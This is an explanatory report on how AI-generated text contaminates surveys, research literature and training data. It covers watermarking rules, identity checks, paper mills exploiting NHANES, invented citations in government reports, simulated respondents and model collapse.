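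Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which around 190 organisations have signed. Under the code, most content needs both a signed note in its metadata and a watermark, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Plain text needs only the watermark, because it has nowhere to store a note. Text under 200 tokens, which is roughly 150 words according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), needs no mark.

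The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July that explain what else falls outside the duty. Together with the code, they exempt most of what an AI model would add to a survey.

| Record | Must it carry a mark? |
|---|---|
| Boxes that an AI agent ticks on a survey form | No. Browser actions don't count as content |
| A 20-word answer to an open question | No. The code exempts very short text |
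| A 400-word consultation letter drafted by AI | Yes, although rewriting can remove the mark |
| A person's own letter after AI corrected its grammar or translated it | No, although a company may mark it anyway |
| A generated photograph of a butterfly | Yes |
| Anything AI generated before 2 August 2026 | No |

The Act also requires AI agents to tell the people they deal with that they are AI, and the guidelines add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for. This probably doesn't cover an agent filling in an online questionnaire, because a questionnaire isn't a person. Professional users must label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. Private correspondence doesn't count as published, so this rule may not apply to a campaign company's letters to a council. Someone who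 uses a chatbot for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label anything, although the chatbot's provider still has to mark its output.

The Commission stresses that marks show how content was made, not who made it, and that companies shouldn't process information about the creator in order to mark it. This protects users' privacy, but it also means an agency can't tell from the watermarks whether 10,000 letters came from one campaign or from 10,000 residents who each asked a chatbot for help.

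Statistical agencies have to keep individual answers confidential, so they can't check respondents' comments for these marks by sending them to an AI company's website. The guidelines say that detection tools should ideally run on the user's own computer, including inside isolated networks, which would solve this problem. The code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until they do, an agency may have to run each company's detector separately. Even if none of them flags a text, it may still come from a model whose maker ignores the rules.

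### Identity checks and proof of personhood

An identity check shows that a real person holds an account, or did when it was opened. Governments can make such checks fairly reliable. India's Aadhaar system has given more than a billion people ID numbers linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. EU countries are introducing digital identity wallets, which are phone apps that hold official credentials and can confirm, for example, that the holder is over 18 without revealing other details.

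The Commission suggests that these wallets could also hold credentials for AI agents, showing which agent is acting and on whose authority. A tax office could then accept a form from an agent that openly acts for its owner. Survey organisers could use the same credential to turn agents away, but an agent that used its owner's login instead of presenting the credential would look like the owner.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to show that someone is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, without giving their name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. In the more private designs, a credential works as follows:

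1. The issuer checks the person once and puts a secret number on their phone.
2. When the person comments on a proposal, the phone combines the secret with the name of the consultation to calculate a code.
3. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the code comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. A second comment from the same person produces the same code, so the organisers can count that person once. In any other consultation the code is different, so nobody can link the two.

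Personhood credentials would have stopped the student who flooded the FCC's net neutrality consultation. They wouldn't stop people from pasting in chatbot text or lending out their credentials. A market in credentials could develop, like the one in survey accounts. If people rented theirs out for $5 a comment, 20,000 comments would cost $100,000, which a large company could afford but a student couldn't.

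These schemes also have drawbacks for honest people. A person can replace a stolen password but not an iris, so a leaked biometric database does permanent harm. Data protection authorities in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered World to stop collecting such data. If one government both issues the credentials and runs the consultation, a badly designed system would let officials work out who had criticised them. Very few people can check the design, so a tenant or a whistleblower has to trust it.

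Some people can't get or use the credential. In India, fingerprint scanners have failed to recognise older people and manual labourers whose fingerprints had worn down, and some of them have gone without food rations as a result. In a survey, excluding such people also distorts the result. Suppose that a government asks how many adults struggle to use online services and requires a digital identity to answer. If 10% of adults don't have one, and 60% of them struggle compared with 10% of everyone else, the true figure is

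0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

The survey would report 10%.

The strongest evidence that a person is answering a survey comes from an interviewer who watches them do it in person. This method is expensive, and the survey's managers have to trust the interviewer. It also can't show that the respondent believes what they say.

### Recording the use of AI in metadata

Agencies can at least tell users what they know about where a figure came from. They already have fields for this in SDMX tables, in the Data Documentation Initiative's (DDI) survey format and in the standard report that European statistical offices publish with each dataset.

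| What a user wants to know | Where an agency records it | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Source data" in the European report | Random survey of 5,000 households |
| Method | "Data compilation" in the European report, mode of collection in DDI | Online form, then home visits; 6% of incomes imputed |
| Version | Version statement in DDI | Version 2.1, 4 March 2026 |
| Revision | "Data revision" in the European report | Replaces version 2.0, which used the wrong weights |
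| Status of one number | Observation status in SDMX | P for provisional, E for estimated, I for imputed |

Statistical agencies already have their own AI use to record. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 survey of 41 statistical organisations, 46% of which were using or testing generative AI to process data. The Bank for International Settlements built an AI tool that corrects grammar, institution names and other details in metadata. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used a language model to help update its classification of occupations, which may have saved more than 1,600 hours of work. The bureau disclosed this when it published the draft for comment, and explained how staff had reviewed the text. According to Choi and colleagues, nobody who commented objected to the use of AI.

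Someone who downloads only the table can easily miss a note like that in a report. An "AI use" field beside each record or figure would be harder to miss. It would need one code for what the AI did and another for how the agency knows. The first might have six values: no AI, AI helped the respondent, AI sorted or translated a real answer, AI estimated a missing value, AI generated the whole record, and unknown. The second would show whether the information came from the agency's own logs, a respondent's declaration, or a detector's result.

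This would need little new technology. An SDMX table can already carry coded attributes for a whole dataset, a series or a single number, so agencies would mainly have to agree on the list of codes. PROV, the web standard for recording a file's history, already distinguishes people, organisations and software as the agents responsible for a step. A record in that format could include the AI model's name and version, the date and the instructions the model received.

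The value "unknown" has to stay separate from "no AI". If software filled every blank with "no AI", users would think the agency had confirmed that no AI was used. The share of unknown records also lets users work out a range for the true rate. If 62% of the records in a survey show a rented home, and AI may have invented up to 12% of them all, the true share of renters could be from about 57% to 70%.

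The field would be accurate for the agency's own work but much less accurate for what respondents did at home, because people tend to under-report their AI use, as the survey workers questioned by Sehgal and colleagues appear to have done. Declared AI use is therefore worth recording, but a declaration that no AI was used is weak evidence that none was.

Labels also have to stay attached when AI tools pass on official figures. A side event at the UN Statistical Commission in March 2026, *(Part 1) Friday Seminar on Emerging Issues*, set the goal that people who find statistics through AI should be told clearly where the figures came from and how old they are. An agency can sign the data and its metadata together, so that deleting the AI-use field makes the signature check fail. But if someone copies only the numbers into a new spreadsheet, the copy has neither the label nor the signature.

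## How does contaminated material reach policy evidence?

Few ministers work with datasets themselves. A researcher analyses the data and publishes a study, and other researchers combine several studies in a review. A civil servant or consultant then quotes the review in a report, which somebody uses to make a decision. Errors can enter at any stage, and people at the later stages tend to assume that someone has already checked. Contaminated material can also reach decision-makers directly, as may have happened when the South Coast board received 20,000 emails before its vote.

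| Stage | Typical error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Invented survey answers | The agency, by contacting a sample of respondents again |
| Study | One lucky result out of hundreds of tests | The journal, by asking for every test the researchers ran |
| Review | Several studies of the same participants, treated as independent | The reviewers, by grouping studies that share a dataset |
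| Report | A reference to a paper that doesn't exist | The department that ordered the report, by looking up its sources |
| Decision | An out-of-date figure from a chatbot | The adviser, by opening the agency's own table |

Contaminated data and careless analysis of clean data can produce the same false conclusion, but they need different remedies. Anyone who has genuine records can redo a careless analysis, but redoing it gives the same wrong answer if fake respondents supplied some of the records, as in the Quiet Revival survey.

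### Thousands of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a good example of a clean data source. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) aims to recruit about 10,000 people for each two-year round, and its staff interview them, examine them and run laboratory tests. Respondents have to give blood in person, so a chatbot can't complete the whole survey for them. Anyone can download the results without registering, and free software packages load them into an analysis program.

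Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two databases of scientific papers for NHANES studies that linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. They found 341 in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. The search covered only papers with certain words in the title, so it probably missed many others.

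The team saw signs of paper mills, covert businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated papers to people who want to be listed as authors. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), a group that included some of the same researchers, then looked for papers that repeated each other. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, they counted 411 papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that shared a factor, a condition and a population with at least one other. In one year, six papers linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

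| Year | Single-factor papers (Suchak and colleagues) | Papers that repeat each other (Maupin and colleagues) | All NHANES papers (Maupin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 3 | 1,944 |
| 2022 | 33 | 12 | 2,535 |
| 2024 | 190 (to 9 October) | 198 | 5,182 |

To test whether AI could help someone produce such papers, Maupin's team had language models rewrite three published ones. Each took about two hours, including corrections by hand. A leading plagiarism checker matched no more than 5% of any rewritten paper to a single source, a level that editors usually ignore. The experiment tested only the software, so a careful editor might still have rejected all three.

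Neither team measured how many of the published papers involved AI. The timing of the surge is consistent with AI use, but also with other explanations. Lead authors based in China wrote 2 of the 25 single-factor papers from before 2021 and 292 of the 316 since, so a change in publishing incentives there could account for part of the surge.

The problem extends beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 health datasets and found signs of paper-mill activity in nine. Studies using those nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total was 11,577 above the number the team forecast from the trend before 2023, according to GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026). That excess includes useful papers as well as worthless ones, since AI also helps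 honest researchers work faster.

### Why testing one factor at a time misleads

A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the observed one if no link really exists. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The latest NHANES round has over 700 variables. If someone tested 700 variables that had no connection with depression, about 35 would still look significant. Thirty-five teams could each publish one of these results, and readers would never hear about the other 665 tests.

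Suchak's team found 28 papers that linked a single factor to depression. None had corrected for the number of tests. The team applied a standard correction, which ranks the *m* results from the smallest p-value (*k* = 1) to the largest and then calculates

adjusted p = *p* × *m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*) ÷ *k*

For 28 results, *m* times the sum in brackets is about 110. Inflammatory bowel disease had the thirteenth smallest p-value, 0.002, which becomes 0.002 × 110 ÷ 13 = 0.017 and remains significant. Muscle mass had the fifteenth smallest, 0.008, which becomes 0.059 and is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

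The correction may be too lenient, because it counts only published tests. If 0.002 were the thirteenth smallest p-value among 700 tests, the adjusted value would be about 0.77. Counting all 700 may be too strict, though, because many of the variables have no plausible connection with depression and nobody would have tested them. The 15 links that failed may still be real, but the evidence for them is much weaker than each paper suggested.

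Researchers can also try different subsets of the data until one gives the result they want. Of 14 papers about a particular measure of inflammation, only four used every available year. Two of the others linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and one with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had collected the necessary data since 1999. Ten two-year survey rounds can form 55 unbroken periods, and analysing men, women and everyone separately for each period gives 165 possible analyses. These overlap, so they give fewer than 165 independent chances of a fluke, but still far more than one.

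A real link can also mislead. Three of the papers that Maupin's team examined reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A fuller analysis of NHANES found that the link disappeared after allowing for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them and the fuller one had two. A health ministry that judged the evidence by counting papers or citations might recommend vitamin D supplements to people who need help affording food.

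### From studies to guidelines

Reviews can make a weak finding look stronger by counting it several times. Suppose a study finds a 10% higher risk of kidney disease, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points, so the result could easily be chance. If a reviewer combines six papers on the same participants as if they were separate studies, the calculated margin falls to 15 ÷ √6, or about 6 points. The link then looks solid, although the review includes no additional participants.

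Weak and fraudulent studies reach official advice. Nearly 2,000 papers have an author who claims to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a scheme for selling authorship. Clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026). In 2025 Chang Xu and others removed retracted trials from about 3,900 meta-analyses, which are reviews that pool the numbers from several studies. Roughly one in six gained or lost statistical significance. Distorted reviews like these had guided 157 clinical guidelines, many of them still current, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Quality Over Quantity* (2026). Most of the retracted trials were older than ChatGPT, so bad studies were reaching official advice before AI made them easier to produce.

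### What journals and the data's owner did

Frontiers, which published 22% of the papers in Suchak's sample, now requires studies that only analyse public data to add new experiments or further data from the researchers' own institution. In a year it rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts for being simple queries of public data, including over 3,000 based on NHANES, according to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by MedPage Today. The non-profit publisher PLOS has set common standards for all its journals on the research question and the age of the data.

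Asking for a second source of data makes statistical sense. If 35 false links pass the test in NHANES, only about one of them would also pass in an independent sample and point in the same direction. But the requirement burdens honest researchers who have no laboratory or patients of their own, who benefit most from free data. Maupin's team also suspects that strict publishers have partly diverted weak papers to other journals.

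Suchak's team wants data owners to follow UK Biobank, a British store of genetic and health data, in giving each project an account number that its papers must quote. That would show how many people had looked for a link and how many had reported one. But UK Biobank is among the nine datasets in which Spick's team found signs of paper mills, so requiring researchers to apply for access isn't enough. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, still argue for safeguards because people can exploit free data like any other public good.

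NCHS (2026) decided to keep NHANES open. US law requires federal agencies to make data public by default, and the centre said that the people who conduct an analysis and the institutions that publish it are responsible for its integrity. It also gave editors a list of things to check, including whether an analysis uses the survey's weights and accounts for staff visiting selected areas instead of sampling the whole country evenly. Ignoring this clustering makes results look more precise than they are.

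These checks would catch incompetent papers, but a paper can pass them all and still report the one significant result out of 700. NCHS acknowledges that its guidance doesn't cover whether a research question is worth asking. This is reasonable for an agency whose job is to publish data, but it leaves journals to catch the most common fault, and some of them earn a fee for every paper they accept.

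### References to papers that don't exist

Language models can cite a nonexistent paper with a real expert's name, a plausible title and a believable date. Such a reference breaks the provenance of a claim even though it adds no fake record to any dataset, because a reader who tries to trace the claim back to its evidence finds nothing.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments. The consultancy Deloitte wrote the review for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and quoted a passage from a court judgment that didn't contain it. In a corrected version in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The reference list had shrunk from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte repaid part of its fee. The department said the substance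 of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The US "Make America Healthy Again" report on childhood illness, released in May 2025 by a commission led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had the same problem. The news site NOTUS found seven references to studies that didn't exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as lead author of a cited paper on teenage anxiety, said she had not written it. Some web addresses in the references contained traces of ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the references, and officials said the report's substance was the same.

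Both governments meant this as reassurance, but an unchanged recommendation can also count against them. If some of its sources turn out to be imaginary, it may have other good sources, or somebody may have chosen it first and added the references afterwards. Readers can tell which only if the corrected report shows the evidence for each claim.

Looking up all 141 references would have taken only about seven hours, at three minutes each. If 14 of them were invented, a civil servant who looked up just 20 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim takes longer, and an AI model can get that wrong too.

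Journals have let through far more invented references than these two reports contained. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 2.5 million biomedical papers and their 125 million references. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs*. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the study, told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that he became interested after an AI tool polishing one of his own articles inserted a false reference. He had checked the references himself, but a journal editor found the false one.

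False alarms were the team's main technical problem, as they are for AI-text detectors. Wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 genuine references would produce 12,500 false alarms among 125 million. The team therefore added several rounds of checks, including human reviewers, and reported an accuracy of 91%. Errors in the method can't easily explain the increase unless they also became more common.

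The analysis found 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. About 36 papers per 10,000 (one in 277) were affected, so each contained fewer than two on average. That looks more like people failing to check a chatbot's work than wholesale fabrication, although in one cancer paper 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. Topaz said the study didn't establish the cause.

Reviews contained 57% more invented references per paper than other articles did. Because reviews also have longer reference lists, their individual references may be no less reliable, but guideline writers rely heavily on reviews. At the time of the check, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. The National Academies' new report, *Corrections and Retractions*, recommends that journals publish corrections more quickly and consistently. Editors could do more by running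 an automatic check before publication for cited papers that don't exist, while the researchers still have a reason to respond.

### Simulated respondents

Having a language model answer survey questions as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio would is cheaper than surveying real people. The "simulated" label is easily lost, for instance when a briefing shortens "1,000 simulated adults" to "1,000 adults". Simulated answers can also be inaccurate even when they are correctly labeled.

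In 2024 Bisbee and others gave ChatGPT the age, income, party and other characteristics of 7,530 people from a US election survey, and asked it how warmly each one felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. The average answers were close to the real ones. The researchers then calculated regression coefficients, which measure how much an answer changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. A July 2026 OECD article points out that 48% of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from those based on people, and that a third of that 48%, or about 15% of all the coefficients, had the wrong sign. In a survey on welfare, an error like that could suggest that support for a benefit rises with income when it falls.

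The same instructions also produced different answers in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model. All of these figures come from a model that is now several generations old, so they don't show how current models perform.

A later test in Chile, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025), compared models' answers with those of 1,482 people interviewed in person for a 2024 random-sample survey. The models were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust in institutions, but their results were much less consistent on other subjects. They matched people aged 45 to 59 better than other age groups. A consultancy helped fund the work.

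High accuracy on trust may be easier to achieve than it sounds. If 92% of people say they have little or no confidence in political parties, a program that gives that answer for everyone is right 92% of the time without identifying any of the other 8%. The simulation also needed a real survey to supply its 1,482 profiles. Its biggest limitation for government is that it draws on what people wrote before the model's training ended, whereas agencies repeat surveys mainly to find out what has changed since.

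Simulation is better used to test a questionnaire before people see it. An agency could send 1,000 simulated households through an online form to find a question that a widower should be able to skip but can't, or ask a model to list the ways someone might misread "household income". If the model misses a problem, the agency is no worse off than without it, and the published figures still come from people. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard, 2026) reports that Kristina Gligorić of Johns Hopkins University proposed such uses at a meeting of US government statisticians. She warned that models may produce the answers researchers expect. By the standard discussed there, simulated answers have to improve the final estimates and hold up against known benchmarks, not just sound plausible.

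That standard rules out some kinds of planning. The simulated answers in the 2024 study varied too little. A researcher who used them to plan a survey on whether hostility between the parties had grown would have concluded that 33 people were enough, when the real answers implied about 300. An agency should also keep testing questions on a few real people, because a model won't have trouble reading small print or take offence at a question about marriage.

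### Official figures through a chatbot

An accurate figure can mislead if it appears without its date, its definition or a note about a revision. Suppose an agency publishes a provisional unemployment rate of 4.3% for September, then revises it to 4.6% and marks the change on its website. A chatbot that learned the old figure from news stories may keep repeating it without mentioning the revision. It could also repeat the withdrawn claim that churchgoing among young British adults had quadrupled, since far more pages reported the claim than its withdrawal.

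The OECD cites a 2025 experiment in which Thelwall and others asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that discontinued statistical series could survive in the same way, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Chatbots that search the web are more likely to find a retraction notice, provided they check the journal's page rather than a copy of the paper.

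The UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era* warns that when no reliable official figure exists, an AI system may supply an estimate that looks authoritative. This matters most in poorer countries, where statistical agencies have less money and publish fewer figures. A made-up poverty rate for an unsurveyed district could end up in a grant application, then in a ministry's plan, and then on websites used to train later chatbots.

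Agencies have responded partly by making their releases easier for software to read. A labelled format such as SDMX attaches the unit, period and status to each number, so a program doesn't have to infer them from a heading. The OECD cites research in which an AI system retrieved the right information 90.7% of the time from well-structured policy documents and 85.6% from less structured ones. The two collections probably differed in other ways too, so this is only modest evidence that good structure helps.

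Some agencies also let AI models query their databases directly. The U.S. Census Bureau has published software for this that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data. When someone asks for a county's median income, the model retrieves the current figure from the Bureau's data service and uses it to write the answer. The model doesn't have to rely on an old figure from its training, but it can still choose the wrong table, such as one for families instead of households, or leave out the margin of error.

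The OECD argues that statistical offices should take responsibility for the whole path from data to user. They would publish well-documented data for AI systems, monitor how those systems restate official figures, and set standards for unofficial data that governments use. The UN's statisticians similarly want the offices to be the verifiable source of record, and want labels to distinguish observed figures from modelled ones wherever people use them.

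The case for giving this job to statistical offices is that they know what the figures mean and don't sell chatbots. But they have little power to do it, since they can't see people's private conversations with chatbots or make AI companies correct an answer. Many also lack the staff for their existing work. The OECD says there is no clear evidence yet on whether chatbots raise or lower trust in official statistics.

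A small office could still monitor chatbots by putting the same 200 questions to the most popular ones each month and comparing their answers with the published tables. It could score the figure, the date and the caveats separately. If a chatbot got 10% of the figures wrong, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, precise enough to show which products were worst. Publishing the scores alongside the office's statistics would give companies a reason to fix the errors, and the office would need no new legal power to do it.

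## What does contamination do to models trained on public data?

AI companies train language models on much of the same material that officials and researchers rely on, so machine-written records can shape later models. A model trained once on contaminated data learns from a mixture of real and invented material, much like a survey that includes fake answers. A less familiar problem, called model collapse, arises when each new model trains on the output of earlier ones, and quality and variety decline each time. Researchers agree that this happens when machine-written text replaces human text, but disagree about how much harm results when developers mix the two.

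### How public data enters training

Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected public web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Its snapshots since 2019 average 2.7 billion pages each, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Before training a model, a developer extracts the main text of each page, removes duplicates, discards pages that a filter scores as poor, and adds text from other sources.

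In 2023, Meta published a breakdown of the training data for its first Llama model. Web crawls supplied 82% of it. Wikipedia, books and code from the open repository GitHub supplied 4.5% each, research papers from arXiv 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Companies have since disclosed much less about their training data, while the amount they use has grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

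Crawlers copy government documents from official websites, and developers also download whole collections of them. The Pile, an open training set from 2020, included US court opinions, patents, summaries of health research grants and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

Contamination can survive cleaning, as in the complaints that the CFPB published until August 2026. Removing duplicates would delete the extra copies of identical letters but miss most of the identity theft letters that software seems to have reworded. A model trained on the reworded letters would learn a template as though thousands of people had each described a theft that way.

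### How much of the web AI writes

Researchers estimate how much of the web contains AI text by running detectors on samples of pages. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They used snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online, to measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing.

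Other estimates range from a tenth to a half. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026) found signs of AI on 10% of English pages in July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026) used pages sampled from the Internet Archive to estimate that by mid-2025 about 35% of new English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that half of new English articles in early 2026 were written mainly by AI, a share that had barely changed in a year.

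| Study | What it counted | AI share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | 24% | Relies mostly on one detector, which is weak outside English |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | 10% | No correction for detector errors |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Few pages carry a date |
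| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | 35% | Judges each page by its longest paragraph |
| Graphite | New English articles | 50% | Covers only pages coded as articles |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from whether they count only new pages or all pages. A crawl includes many pages from before ChatGPT, which lower the overall AI share. If AI keeps writing half of new articles, its share of the whole web will still rise each year, because humans wrote most of the existing pages. Graphite is a marketing company that advises clients on search rankings, so it has an interest in the subject, but it tested three detectors on human and AI articles and published their error rates.

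The harder gap to explain is between the two figures for English pages, 10% from Pew and 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues, who used the same detector on the same archive. Pew Research Center acknowledges that this detector wrongly flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also catches only 72% of AI pages, as it did in one of the other team's tests, Pew's corrected figure would be

(10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1) ≈ 13%

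Page length accounts for some of the remaining difference. Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of captured pages with too little text. If the same proportion of English pages were too short, and none of those contained AI writing, the share among all English pages would be 58% of 32.8%, or 19%. The two teams also set different thresholds for how much AI editing counts. This affects their estimates because, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, many articles now combine human and AI work. The true English figure could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

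The estimate for other languages is even weaker. Visokay and colleagues report 17.0% for pages with no English, but in tests their detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages they had no test material for. Their second detector, which they used only on pages with English, did hardly better than chance on real web pages.

Official sites contain less AI text than commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% on .gov pages and 29.5% on .com pages. Pew's figure for .gov is about 1%, but it is based on about five flagged pages out of 669 from 2026. Both .gov figures cover only US public bodies, since British and Canadian government addresses end in .uk and .ca. An official page written with AI help isn't necessarily contaminated if the agency checked it and stands behind it.

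### A worked case of model collapse

A model of a single measurement can show how collapse works. Suppose women's heights in some country follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 163 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. Someone measures 100 women and fits a normal curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes the observed heights most probable. The curve's mean is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance from the sample average. They then draw 100 invented heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those alone, and repeat.

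Each fit comes out slightly too narrow on average. Let *μ* be the mean and *σ*² the variance of the curve that produced the points, *n* the number of points, and *x̄* their average. For any sample,

average of (*x* − *x̄*)² = average of (*x* − *μ*)² − (*x̄* − *μ*)²

On average, the first term on the right equals *σ*² and the second equals *σ*²/*n*, because the average of *n* points typically misses the true mean by that much. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore

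*σ*² − *σ*²/*n* = *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)

After *k* rounds, the expected variance is *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 100 points and 100 rounds, 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37, so about 37% of the variance is left and the standard deviation falls from 7 cm to about 4.2 cm. If the mean stayed at 163 cm, the share of women taller than 177 cm would fall from one in 44 to about one in 2,000.

The mean drifts, though. Each round's average differs slightly from the last, and these differences add up to a typical error of 5.6 cm after 100 rounds. In this example, the variance lost from the curve exactly equals the expected squared error in its mean. The model ends up with heights that are less varied and centred on the wrong value.

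The 37% figure also overstates how much variance usually survives, because it is an average raised by a few repetitions in which the spread grows. A typical repetition keeps only about 13% of the variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the average shrinkage, but a typical repetition still keeps only about 36%.

More data slows the process. With 10,000 points, 99% of the expected variance is left after 100 rounds. But if 100 of those 10,000 women belong to a minority whose heights the model fits separately, the variance within that minority shrinks as fast as in the first example, even though the population as a whole keeps nearly all of its variance.

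### The experiment that made model collapse famous

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters further on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles, where a higher score means worse prediction of the text. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34, but it rose by 20 to 28 points over the following generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

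When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly. The team generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which discards unusual wording and probably made the main result look worse.

They also explained why rare things disappear first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts and a model writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. For a fact in one of every 100 texts, the chance is about 0.004%. Once a fact is missing from one generation's training data, later generations can recover it only from a real source. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple version of this process, with no fresh data, every run ends with a single repeated value.

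### Adding data instead of replacing it

New web pages add to the old ones without replacing all of them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

They proved their main result for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a rent, from *d* characteristics of each case. Suppose that every round adds *T* cases and that random noise with variance *σ*² affects each rent. With replacement, the error after *n* rounds is *σ*²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*, so it grows without limit. With accumulation it is

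*σ*²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The model in round *n* equals the previous model plus that round's new noise divided by *n*. Squaring the error turns 1/*n* into 1/*n*², and the sum of those terms is finite.

The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which each round discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set. The last column applies the same formula to a model that receives the same number of cases, all real, with *T* much larger than *d*.

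| Rounds | Output replaces old data | Replaces it, but in growing amounts | Output joins old data | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit. But the generated data still makes the model slightly worse, whereas the same amount of real data would have made it far better. After 100 rounds, the dataset is 100 times as large but contains no more information about rents than the first batch.

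The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters got worse under replacement and stayed level or improved under accumulation. The "real" text was children's stories that OpenAI's models had written, so these tests didn't measure whether models lose the variety of human writing. A model that generated faces slowly got worse even under accumulation. It still produced both men and women but stopped producing glasses and other accessories.

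### What researchers have found since

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the accumulating model in the table has collapsed, since its error after 100 rounds is over 160 times that of the model with real data. The second definition is more useful to a public body deciding whether to let synthetic records into a dataset, because the alternative is usually to collect more real ones.

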